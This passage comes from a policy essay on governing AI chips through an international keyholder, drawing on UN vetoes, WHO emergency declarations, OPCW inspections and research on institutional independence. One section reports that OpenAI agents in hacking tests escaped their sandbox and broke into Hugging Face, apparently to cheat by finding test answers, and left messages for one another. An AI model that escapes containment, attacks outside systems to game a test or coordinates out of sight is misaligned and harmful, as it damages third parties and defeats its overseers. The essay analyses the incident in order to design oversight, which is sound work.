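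If a state may not sign for its own companies, a run by an American company would need five of the other six signatures, so two refusals would block it. The threshold should fall to four in such cases, so that blocking a run again takes three refusals.

### When allies vote together

If the United States, Britain and Japan always vote together, they gain under both rules. When chips stop without approval, the three can block any Chinese run, because the other four keyholders can approve nothing without them. When chips stop only on a vote, the three can protect their own runs from the other four. China needs two partners to block a run or protect its own.

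If two more keyholders joined the alliance, its five members could always approve their own runs and refuse China's. China would in effect be subject to a rule made by one bloc, even though the threshold would look like a demanding supermajority.

An alliance also makes accidental or unreasonable refusals more damaging. If each of the seven keyholders independently refuses one request in ten, three or more refuse the same request about 2.6 per cent of the time. If three of them always vote the same way, this rises to about 10 per cent, because one decision produces three refusals. If approval had to be unanimous, seven independent keyholders would block 52 per cent of requests.

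Permanent members do sometimes veto together. Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. From 2007 to 2025, China cast fifteen vetoes, all together with Russia. But China has often abstained when Russia vetoed alone, so even close partners do not behave exactly like one keyholder.

A treaty could give each alliance a single key, much as Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states might share one. But states would have difficulty agreeing on who is allied with whom, and Britain and Japan would probably not give up their own keys just because they usually agree with Washington. An easier rule would require every approval to include at least one signature from outside the applicant's military alliances. This would stop five allies from approving their own runs alone, but they could still refuse China's.

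### Hostage-taking or consent

Votes on UN membership were a clear example of hostage-taking. For years the Soviet Union vetoed applicants that the West supported, while Western governments withheld the votes that Soviet allies needed. The International Court of Justice advised in 1948 that a member may not make its vote for one country depend on the admission of others, but governments continued to do so. On 13 December 1955 the Republic of China, which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union retaliated against other applicants. The next day a deal admitted sixteen countries together but left out Mongolia and Japan.

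AI licences would be even more useful for such bargaining because they expire. A keyholder could approve an American run in exchange for approval of a Chinese one, or for something unrelated, such as lower tariffs. A clause requiring keyholders to decide only on safety grounds would not prevent this if each government could simply claim safety concerns.

Aarne and Petrie also present the opposite view, that large AI projects should require the consent of every major stakeholder because the consequences could affect everyone. The veto would then protect against a reckless majority. Russia defends the UN veto similarly, saying it should push members to compromise. That is more convincing as a description of 1945 than of Russia's record on Syria, on which it has vetoed eighteen draft resolutions since 2011. But without the veto, the Council might have lost one or more of its most powerful members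 and then had no say over them.

Aarne and Petrie's simple model of whether agreements would last shows why a veto matters to the strongest states. They set the value of keeping an agreement at 1. If winning an AI race is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of then winning is above 74 per cent, or 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9). If the fear of being outvoted lowered the agreement's value to 0.8, the state would gain by breaking it with any chance above 59 per cent. A veto could remove that fear, but another state's veto might lower the value just as much.

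The case for a veto is therefore strongest where a refusal does little harm. A new frontier training run can usually wait, so it is reasonable to require approval and to let a minority block it. Shutting off finished models would immediately disrupt the hospitals and businesses that depend on them, so the chips running those models should stop only if a large majority votes for it. The boundary between training and use would be hard to police, because the same chips can do both and companies increasingly use finished models to do AI research.

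## Emergency decisions at the health and chemical weapons agencies

An AI system that is already causing harm may do most of its damage within hours, before a panel of states could agree on a response. At the WHO, one official has to declare an emergency, whereas an urgent inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless a large majority of governments stops it within twelve hours.

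### From first warning to declaration

Under the International Health Regulations, only the WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". He or she consults the country where the outbreak began, but if they still disagree after 48 hours, the process continues without that country's consent. A committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who makes the decision. The resulting recommendations, for example on travel and trade, are not binding.

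| Outbreak | First official warning | Emergency declared | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |

Director-General Margaret Chan convened the experts on Ebola only on 6 August and declared the emergency two days later, so the experts did not cause the delay. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an independent group set up at the request of the WHO's board, reported that experienced staff had warned much earlier how serious the outbreak was. Either the warnings did not reach senior leaders or the leaders did not recognise their significance.

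The panel also found that some national authorities at first denied the extent of the outbreak, and that WHO officials worried about challenging governments and harming their economies. Critics had already attacked the WHO for declaring an emergency over the 2009 influenza pandemic. The Associated Press later reported on a June 2014 memo in which WHO staff feared that even convening the committee could look like a "hostile act".

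The affected countries had good reason to fear a declaration. More than 40 other countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that the WHO had not recommended, which also made it harder to bring in health workers and supplies. A second independent review, by experts convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, criticized the WHO more harshly. One of the experts, Ashish Jha, called the delay the "most egregious failure" of the response, according to Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015). By May 2015 more than 11,000 people had died (Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015)), though nobody can say how many an earlier declaration would have saved.

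With COVID-19, the committee accounted for about a week of the delay. Its members met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and were almost evenly divided. Several thought it was too early for an all-or-nothing declaration. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus could have declared an emergency anyway, but he waited. He met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing on 28 January and declared the emergency two days later, after the committee changed its advice. Der Spiegel later reported, citing German intelligence, that Xi had asked Tedros on 21 January to delay a global warning. The WHO denied that the two men had spoken that day.

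The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency at the committee's first meeting. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments did little after the declaration. With expiring licences, a keyholder's decision would take effect without governments having to act, but affected governments would probably lobby against it even harder for that reason.

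In July 2022 Tedros declared an emergency over mpox although committee members had opposed it by nine to six. No Director-General had gone against the committee's majority in this way before. Opponents argued that the disease was rarely fatal and was spreading mostly among men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Tedros gave more weight to its rapid spread to 75 countries. His decision shows that an official can overrule cautious experts, but COVID-19 was a harder test of independence because a single powerful country stood to take much of the blame.

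The Ebola panel recommended an intermediate alert so that the WHO could call for help before it was sure of a full emergency. The WHO said a review committee would let members discuss the idea. The amended regulations, in force since 19 September 2025, instead add a "pandemic emergency" above the existing level. The United States rejected the amendments. A keyholder would need an intermediate alert more than a higher one, because it would let officials restrict a suspicious system to limited use on evidence too weak to justify shutting it down.

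### The inspection nobody requests

In 1992 some people expected governments to request at least three or four "challenge inspections" a year under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Mathews, who had worked on the treaty for two decades. No state is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The requesting government sends its request to the OPCW's Executive Council and to its Director-General, who checks that it is complete and starts preparing immediately. The state to be inspected gets at least twelve hours' notice before the team arrives.

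The Council can also stop the inspection within twelve hours of receiving the request, if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. Eleven members can therefore let the inspection proceed by abstaining or staying away. When governments dismissed the OPCW's first head in 2002, abstentions likewise helped the side that wanted to act.

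The inspection itself is slower. Asada, in the same volume as Mathews, calculates that the suspect state can have about five days between the notice and the team's access to the site. The state may also cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets. Experts thought this tolerable for chemical weapons because instruments can detect traces in a reaction vessel even after thorough cleaning. At a data centre, staff could delete a model or copy it elsewhere in far less than five days.

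Governments have mostly preferred quieter methods. The United States told the convention's first review conference, in 2003, that it had often resolved concerns through consultations. Governments also disagreed about when an inspection was acceptable. China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, wanted it to be a last resort. Britain said it would not wait for consultations in an urgent case, a position the treaty's wording supports.

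An inspection might also find nothing. After someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent in 2020, 45 countries asked Russia questions instead of demanding an inspection. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW expert, told RFE/RL that it was unclear whether a challenge inspection could reveal production of small quantities. If an inspection had found nothing, Russia could have claimed that the OPCW had cleared it. Meier and Kelle (2021) describe the questions as the least confrontational approach available and a way for Russia to save face.

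A request must also include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. The accused could retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's laboratories. The government making the request bears these risks, while every other member benefits from a successful inspection.

The United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Inspectors might have reached a site within that week, but Syria would have had several days to move or hide material, and an inspection would not have punished anyone.

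Russia has not faced a challenge inspection, even though it is a suspect with little support on the Council. It has failed to win a seat there four times in a row, most recently with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (Vologodskaya). In early 2026 Britain was still asking Russia to answer written questions about Navalny (UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). In November Britain called on the OPCW to identify who was responsible for using chemicals as weapons in Ukraine (UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

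Asada considers deterrence the main purpose of challenge inspections, and they may have deterred some cheating even though none has ever taken place. But a threat that nobody carries out for almost thirty years becomes less believable. An emergency procedure for AI should not depend on one government being willing to accuse another. The keyholder's own staff should be able to start it, as the WHO's Director-General can, and governments should be able to stop it only by a large majority.

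### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could hack. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers.

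According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents obtained confidential settings from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 16:07 they were running their own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. This took about eleven and a half hours, slightly less than the OPCW's Council has to consider stopping an inspection.

The attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. On 16 July Hugging Face announced the break-in and said it had informed the police but did not know which model was responsible (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

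A security alert at 12:03 on 19 July led OpenAI to start shutting down its hacking tests at 17:37. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

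OpenAI was slower than the nine days from 11 to 20 July suggest, because it had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal software store. They took the store offline, fixed what they had found and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

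OpenAI took 22 days from the first warning to the decision that ended the tests. By the same measure, the WHO took 30 days for COVID-19. The WHO had to deal with a foreign government and incomplete reports from abroad, while OpenAI controlled its own computers and could have stopped the tests at any time. Diplomacy therefore only partly explains why organizations react slowly. Staff at both organizations had early evidence, but the people with authority did not understand it or thought it too weak to justify an interruption.

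### Approving, suspending and restoring

Approving a planned training run is a keyholder's least urgent decision, because a company can apply weeks in advance. There is no good reason to let one official approve a new run under emergency powers.

Suspending a running system can't wait for a full technical review and several signatures. Hugging Face fought off the attack without knowing who was behind it, and a keyholder should likewise be able to act before investigators establish the cause. But the keyholder could reliably stop the chips only by letting their licences expire. If OpenAI's chips had received eighteen-day licences on 26 June, they could have kept running until 14 July, even if the keyholder had refused every renewal after the first alert. Tests of dangerous abilities would need licences that last a day or less and renew automatically unless an official objects.

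A licensing system might not have covered these tests. OpenAI's agents were running existing models, and the tests may have used too few chips to count as a large workload. The treaty would need a separate rule for dangerous tests of any size, and the keyholder would have to rely on companies to declare them.

A suspension should also be narrow. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands, so the company ran a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. If a keyholder responded to a cyberattack by shutting down every advanced model, it could also stop the victim from using AI to defend itself.

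Restoring service should usually take longer than suspending it. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after it discovered the administrator access, and the agents were on the internet within about a day. The people who repaired the software store had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but the leaders of incident response had not yet grasped that the agents were leaving messages for one another. A second team should confirm that the cause is understood before a dangerous test restarts. For a hospital's system, the keyholder could instead let an earlier, approved version run during the investigation.

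OpenAI has since said it will clarify who may pause affected work and who may approve restarting it. An international keyholder would have to settle these questions before its first emergency, because the company, the host government and the keyholder might each expect one of the others to decide.

### Emergency powers with an expiry date

The WHO's emergency recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency is declared. In practice, the WHO has repeatedly renewed its recommendations on polio since 2014. There are good medical reasons to keep fighting polio, but the case shows that an emergency measure can easily become permanent if renewing it never gets harder.

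Each extension of an emergency suspension could require more keyholders to agree. For example, one duty officer could suspend a system for 72 hours, three of seven keyholders could extend the suspension to two weeks, and five would have to approve anything longer. If too few agreed, an established service would automatically get its licence back. A dangerous test would instead need a new approval, because delaying it harms few people besides its owner.

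Even a 72-hour suspension would waste about $7 million of computing time for a training run on 50,000 chips, at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. A government could bribe a duty officer to delay a competitor at a crucial moment, or invent new evidence every few days. The treaty should therefore forbid a second emergency suspension on the same evidence and require a published review within a month.

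The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar safeguard. After every challenge inspection, the Executive Council must consider whether the accusing state abused its right to request one and, if so, whether that state should pay some of the costs. Nobody has tested this rule. If duty officers or their organization had to pay for every mistaken suspension, they might hesitate, as the WHO did over Ebola after critics accused it of overreacting to influenza. Member states should share the cost of honest mistakes through a separate fund, and the keyholder should dismiss officers only for bad faith or serious negligence.

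Some suspensions should be automatic, so that they don't depend on an officer's courage. For example, a sealed test could lose its licence if an AI agent in it gains unauthorised access to another system. This rule would have stopped OpenAI's tests by late June, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, if the company had reported the access promptly. It would also cause false alarms, which is another reason to apply it to tests before extending it to services that many people use.

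For the remaining cases, the treaty could provide for three duty officers in different countries, any one of whom could order the first 72 hours of a suspension. A government that wanted to suppress a warning would have to pressure all three, but it could stop a rival's work by corrupting only one. This tradeoff is probably acceptable, because an abusive suspension ends after three days, while the harm from a missed warning may have no such limit.

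## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments have rarely made international officials reverse a published decision. They have more often taken away something the officials needed, such as access, money or time.

| Case | Who applied pressure | Means | What gave way | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel bank | Nobody so far | None | Nothing | Release rules, never used |
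| IAEA in Iraq, 2003 | United States | Public contradiction | Influence over the invasion | The finding |
| IAEA in Iran, 2025–26 | Iran, Israel, United States | Exclusion, bombing | Access to the uranium | Reports to the Board |
| OPCW, 2002 | United States | Votes, money | The head's job | His right to compensation |
| WTO Appellate Body | United States | Blocked appointments | The whole court | A substitute for some members |
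| International Criminal Court | United States, Russia | Sanctions, prosecutions | Banking, some partners | Rulings and warrants |
| WHO funding | United States | Withdrawal | About a quarter of the staff | A smaller programme |
| UNSCOM in Iraq | United States | Eavesdropping | Trust in its neutrality | Findings on weapons |
| UNESCO | United States | Unpaid dues, departure | Money and posts | Palestine's membership |
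| UN sanctions on Iran | Russia, China | Veto, refusal to comply | Expert monitoring | The sanctions on paper |
| WHO and Ebola, 2014 | Affected governments | Denial of the outbreak's extent | Speed | The power to declare |

The right-hand column mostly lists things that officials or members could do without outside help, such as writing a report or issuing a ruling. They could also sign a licence for AI chips without outside help. But the signers would depend on inspectors who can enter data centres, and access is one of the things that failed in these cases.

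The United States appears in eight of the table's eleven rows. It pays more than most members and can cut people off from the dollar, so it has more ways to apply pressure. It also leaves more evidence, because American officials give reasons in public and talk to reporters. China's control over access to Wuhan in early 2020 left far fewer documents, so the table probably understates pressure from other governments.

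Famous crises are also a poor sample because they leave out organizations that worked for decades without interference and officials who gave in so early that nobody noticed. Research that covers many organizations can partly correct for this.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Political scientists first measured the independence of international organizations by reading their rules. Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson, in *The Independence of International Organizations* (2006), listed design features that should make an organization independent of its member states. They scored a set of regional integration arrangements (groups of neighbouring countries that open their markets to one another) and used regression analysis to test why some were more independent than others. Hooghe and Marks (2016), in *Measuring International Authority*, scored 76 organizations for every year from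 1950, or from their founding if later, to 2010. They measured how far states had given up their individual vetoes and how much authority they had delegated to international bodies.

Such scores show what governments agreed to, but not whether they kept to it. Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, compared the two. He gave 53 organizations up to one point for each of six features:

- The staff propose new policies.
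- The staff draft the budget.
- The staff prepare the governing body's agenda.
- The governing body decides by majority vote (half a point for a supermajority, none for unanimity).
- Some contributions come from donors other than states.
- The organization earns some of its own income.

He scored each organization once from its written rules and once from its practice, using the organizations' financial statements and a survey of their heads. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.35, too weak to be statistically significant in a sample of this size. The rules account for about 12 per cent of the variation in practice. In roughly a third of the organizations, the scores differed by two points or more.

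Lall then compared both scores with how the British, Australian, Swedish, Dutch and Danish governments rated the organizations' performance. On a scale from 0 to 1, each extra point of independence in practice went with a rating about 0.11 higher. Independence on paper made no measurable difference.

Two food agencies in Rome have similar formal rules, but their staff differ in influence. The constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) lets its head propose policies and allows most decisions by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates write the policies, and members decide almost everything by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. At the World Food Programme (WFP), staff write the plans. During the Cold War they got food projects in Cuba, Nicaragua and Vietnam approved despite informal opposition from the United States, the largest donor.

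Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, repeated the analysis for 54 institutions with more years of data and again found that formal independence predicted almost nothing. Successful organizations may also earn more freedom, which would produce the same correlation. Lall tried to separate the two effects statistically and found that independence and performance each strengthened the other, but that independence had the larger effect. This estimate relies partly on data about the organizations' partners, who can improve performance directly. His earlier article avoided using such data for that reason, so the book may overstate the effect of independence.

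The book's findings about what makes organizations independent are less encouraging for a keyholder. Organizations had more freedom if they worked closely with many partners, such as charities, companies and other international bodies, which could defend them against governments. They also had more freedom if governments could not easily observe their work, for example when staff designed aid programmes or ran operations in the field. Organizations that monitored compliance did not have this advantage. A keyholder's decisions would be easy to observe, since a government would know within days that one of its companies had not received a licence. Its most natural partners would be AI companies, and it would sometimes have to refuse them licences.

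These results don't transfer directly to arms inspectors. More than three-quarters of the organizations in the 2017 sample worked in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. The six features also omit dismissal and sanctions, so an organization could score six out of six even if its members were about to remove its head. Still, the gap between rules and practice is a reason not to rely on a well-written treaty.

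### Influence held back for important cases

Averages can also hide the few decisions that matter most. In *Controlling Institutions*, a study of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the WTO and the European Union, Stone (2011) argues that powerful states follow the formal rules in ordinary times and use informal influence when the stakes are high. The United States can therefore control the IMF with a minority of the votes. Other members tolerate this influence because a powerful state with good alternatives would otherwise leave. The powerful state also has a reason to limit its interference, since too much would make the organization less legitimate and less useful to it.

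Stone calls the independence of international organizations "always provisional". The WFP's projects in Cuba seem to contradict him, but food aid was a minor matter in the Cold War. His account and Lall's are compatible if governments leave most of the organizations' work alone and intervene in a few cases.

For a keyholder, that small number could be decisive. Suppose it handles 500 requests a year and a great power dictates the outcome of three, which could be the largest training runs in the world. The keyholder would still decide 99.4 per cent of its cases freely, and its staff might rate it as very independent in a survey.

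### What judges give up for their independence

In *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue that an international court can fully achieve only two of three goals: independence, accountability to governments through reappointment, and transparency about how each judge voted. If governments can see a judge's votes and decide whether to reappoint the judge, they can punish votes they dislike.

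International courts differ in whether judges can serve another term and whether their individual views are made public. Judges at the EU's Court of Justice have renewable terms, but their votes are secret. The European Court of Human Rights publishes separate opinions but gives judges a single nine-year term. Judges at the International Court of Justice are the most exposed to pressure from governments, because they can seek re-election and their opinions are published.

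Dunoff and Pollack relied partly on interviews with judges. Commentators have pointed out that judges have interests besides reappointment, and that the argument borrows heavily from American debates about elected judges. The argument also fits the International Criminal Court poorly. Judges there serve a single nine-year term, so by this reasoning they could safely reveal their votes, but the United States still sanctioned judges for how they voted. Single terms for a keyholder's signers would therefore not be a substitute for secret votes.

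Legal immunity gives incomplete protection. *Extending Autonomy* (2021) argues that governments are nervous about granting international organizations broad independence, so they sign agreements that protect an organization from lawsuits only on their own territory. An official might then be safe in one member state but not in another. A keyholder's treaty could make full immunity for its staff a condition of receiving any licences.

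Accountability need not depend on reappointment. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes a panel whose reports would be written by experts with no current ties to governments or industry. A council of 40 states would approve the experts and could change their text by a two-thirds vote, while a single state could only add a dissenting footnote. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Such a panel only writes reports, so governments have less reason to fight over it than over a body that can stop a training run.

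### Three ways to arrange the signatures

The same principle can apply to keys. Consider three designs that use the same inspectors and safety criteria but differ in who signs:

- Officials of the secretariat sign, and states have no say in individual cases.
- A panel of seven states signs, and the secretariat has no key.
- The secretariat certifies a request and publishes the certificate. After ten days it issues the licences, unless enough states on the panel object.

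In the last of these designs, which has a state block, three of the seven states could stop a new training run, but stopping a service that people already use would take five. The table compares how these designs hold up against the four ways to defeat a keyholder.

| Attack | Secretariat alone | States alone | Secretariat with a state block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force an approval | Pressure the head or a few officials | Win over enough governments | Pressure officials and keep the states from objecting |
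| Block an approval | Sanction officials or exclude inspectors | Find enough states to refuse | Exclude inspectors or find enough objectors |
| Replace the keyholder | Vote out the head | Wait for a change of government | Vote out the head, but states can still object |
| Weaken it | Withhold dues and experts | Deprive the panel of reliable facts | Withhold dues and experts |

Bustani's dismissal is the most serious warning for a secretariat that signs alone. Sanctions can hurt an official more, but dismissal gives someone else control of the keys. The best safeguard is to allow removal only for a specific fault, after a hearing, and by a vote of two-thirds of all members.

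The greatest risk with a panel of states is that two governments might each approve the other's unsafe run, in a deal like the one that ended the deadlock over UN membership in 1955. The panel's signatures should therefore count only if independent inspectors have certified the run, which moves this design closer to a mixed one.

The mixed design depends on a deadline, so the greatest threat to it is a dispute over whether the procedure has validly begun, as when Russia and China denied that the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran had been validly triggered. A treaty could prevent many such disputes by starting the ten days when the certificate appears in a public log and counting only signed objections that arrive before the ten days end. The ten days could then start without anyone ruling on whether the certificate was justified.

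There is also a technical problem, because a chip cannot verify that no state has objected. The secretariat could hold back the licences for ten days, but states could then block them only if it obeyed their objections. A sealed machine could instead release the licences at the deadline unless it had received enough signed objections. It would need tamper protection at least as good as the chips', and copies in several countries so that no single host country could switch it off.

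Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention follow a similar rule, but no state is known to have requested one, so they provide little evidence of how governments would behave under pressure.

A country could defeat all three designs by excluding the inspectors, as Iran did. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial answer. It proposes an international organization that would certify whole countries, while national regulators would deal with the companies. States would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Countries would have to pass laws enforcing these bans to be certified, so governments could avoid enforcement only by acting together. Fewer foreign inspectors would see company secrets, but the organization would have to trust a regulator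 whose own government might want the dangerous run to continue.

Of the three designs, the secretariat with a state block gives the best protection against a forced approval. A government that had captured the head would still need at least five of the seven states to stay silent. This design is worse at preventing obstruction, since either the staff or three states can stop a new run. That weakness is acceptable for frontier training but not for urgent decisions.

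### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The money at stake in one licence decision could exceed the budget of some of these organizations. Renting 50,000 chips for three months at $2 per chip per hour costs about $216 million. In Stone's account, powerful states leave an organization alone in ordinary times. A keyholder for frontier training would have few such times, and every large request might bring the kind of pressure that the IAEA or the OPCW faced once in a decade.

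A few states, above all the United States and China, also host most of the advanced chips. The International Criminal Court could carry on under American sanctions because its host country and most other members wanted it to. If a keyholder's strongest opponent also hosted the largest clusters, support from a hundred other governments would be worth much less. The concentration would help inspectors, who would need reliable access to only a few countries. But as Trager and colleagues note, using a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Once a model had spread, chips in many other countries could run it.

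AI also changes faster than international organizations do. The nuclear fuel bank received its first cylinder of uranium thirteen years after NTI's offer. Morse and colleagues propose a yearly report for the UN panel, which they note is much faster than the cycle of the UN's climate panel, but even a year is a long time for rules about AI training. A new keyholder might not need decades to become independent, though. Lall found that younger institutions had, if anything, slightly more freedom in practice than older ones. A new keyholder would still have to find partners willing to defend it, and it might face its hardest decision in its first year.

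The largest difference is that a keyholder's refusal to sign could take effect without a police force or the Security Council, if the hardware could resist a state, which it cannot yet do. This would make a keyholder much more powerful than any of the organizations in the table, and harder to create. If Stone is right, powerful states accept formal rules partly because they can get around them informally when it matters. Chips that nobody could unlock without the keyholder's signature would take that option away. The United States and China would then want their exceptions written into the treaty before they joined, such as a right to withdraw at short notice or to run military clusters without licences.
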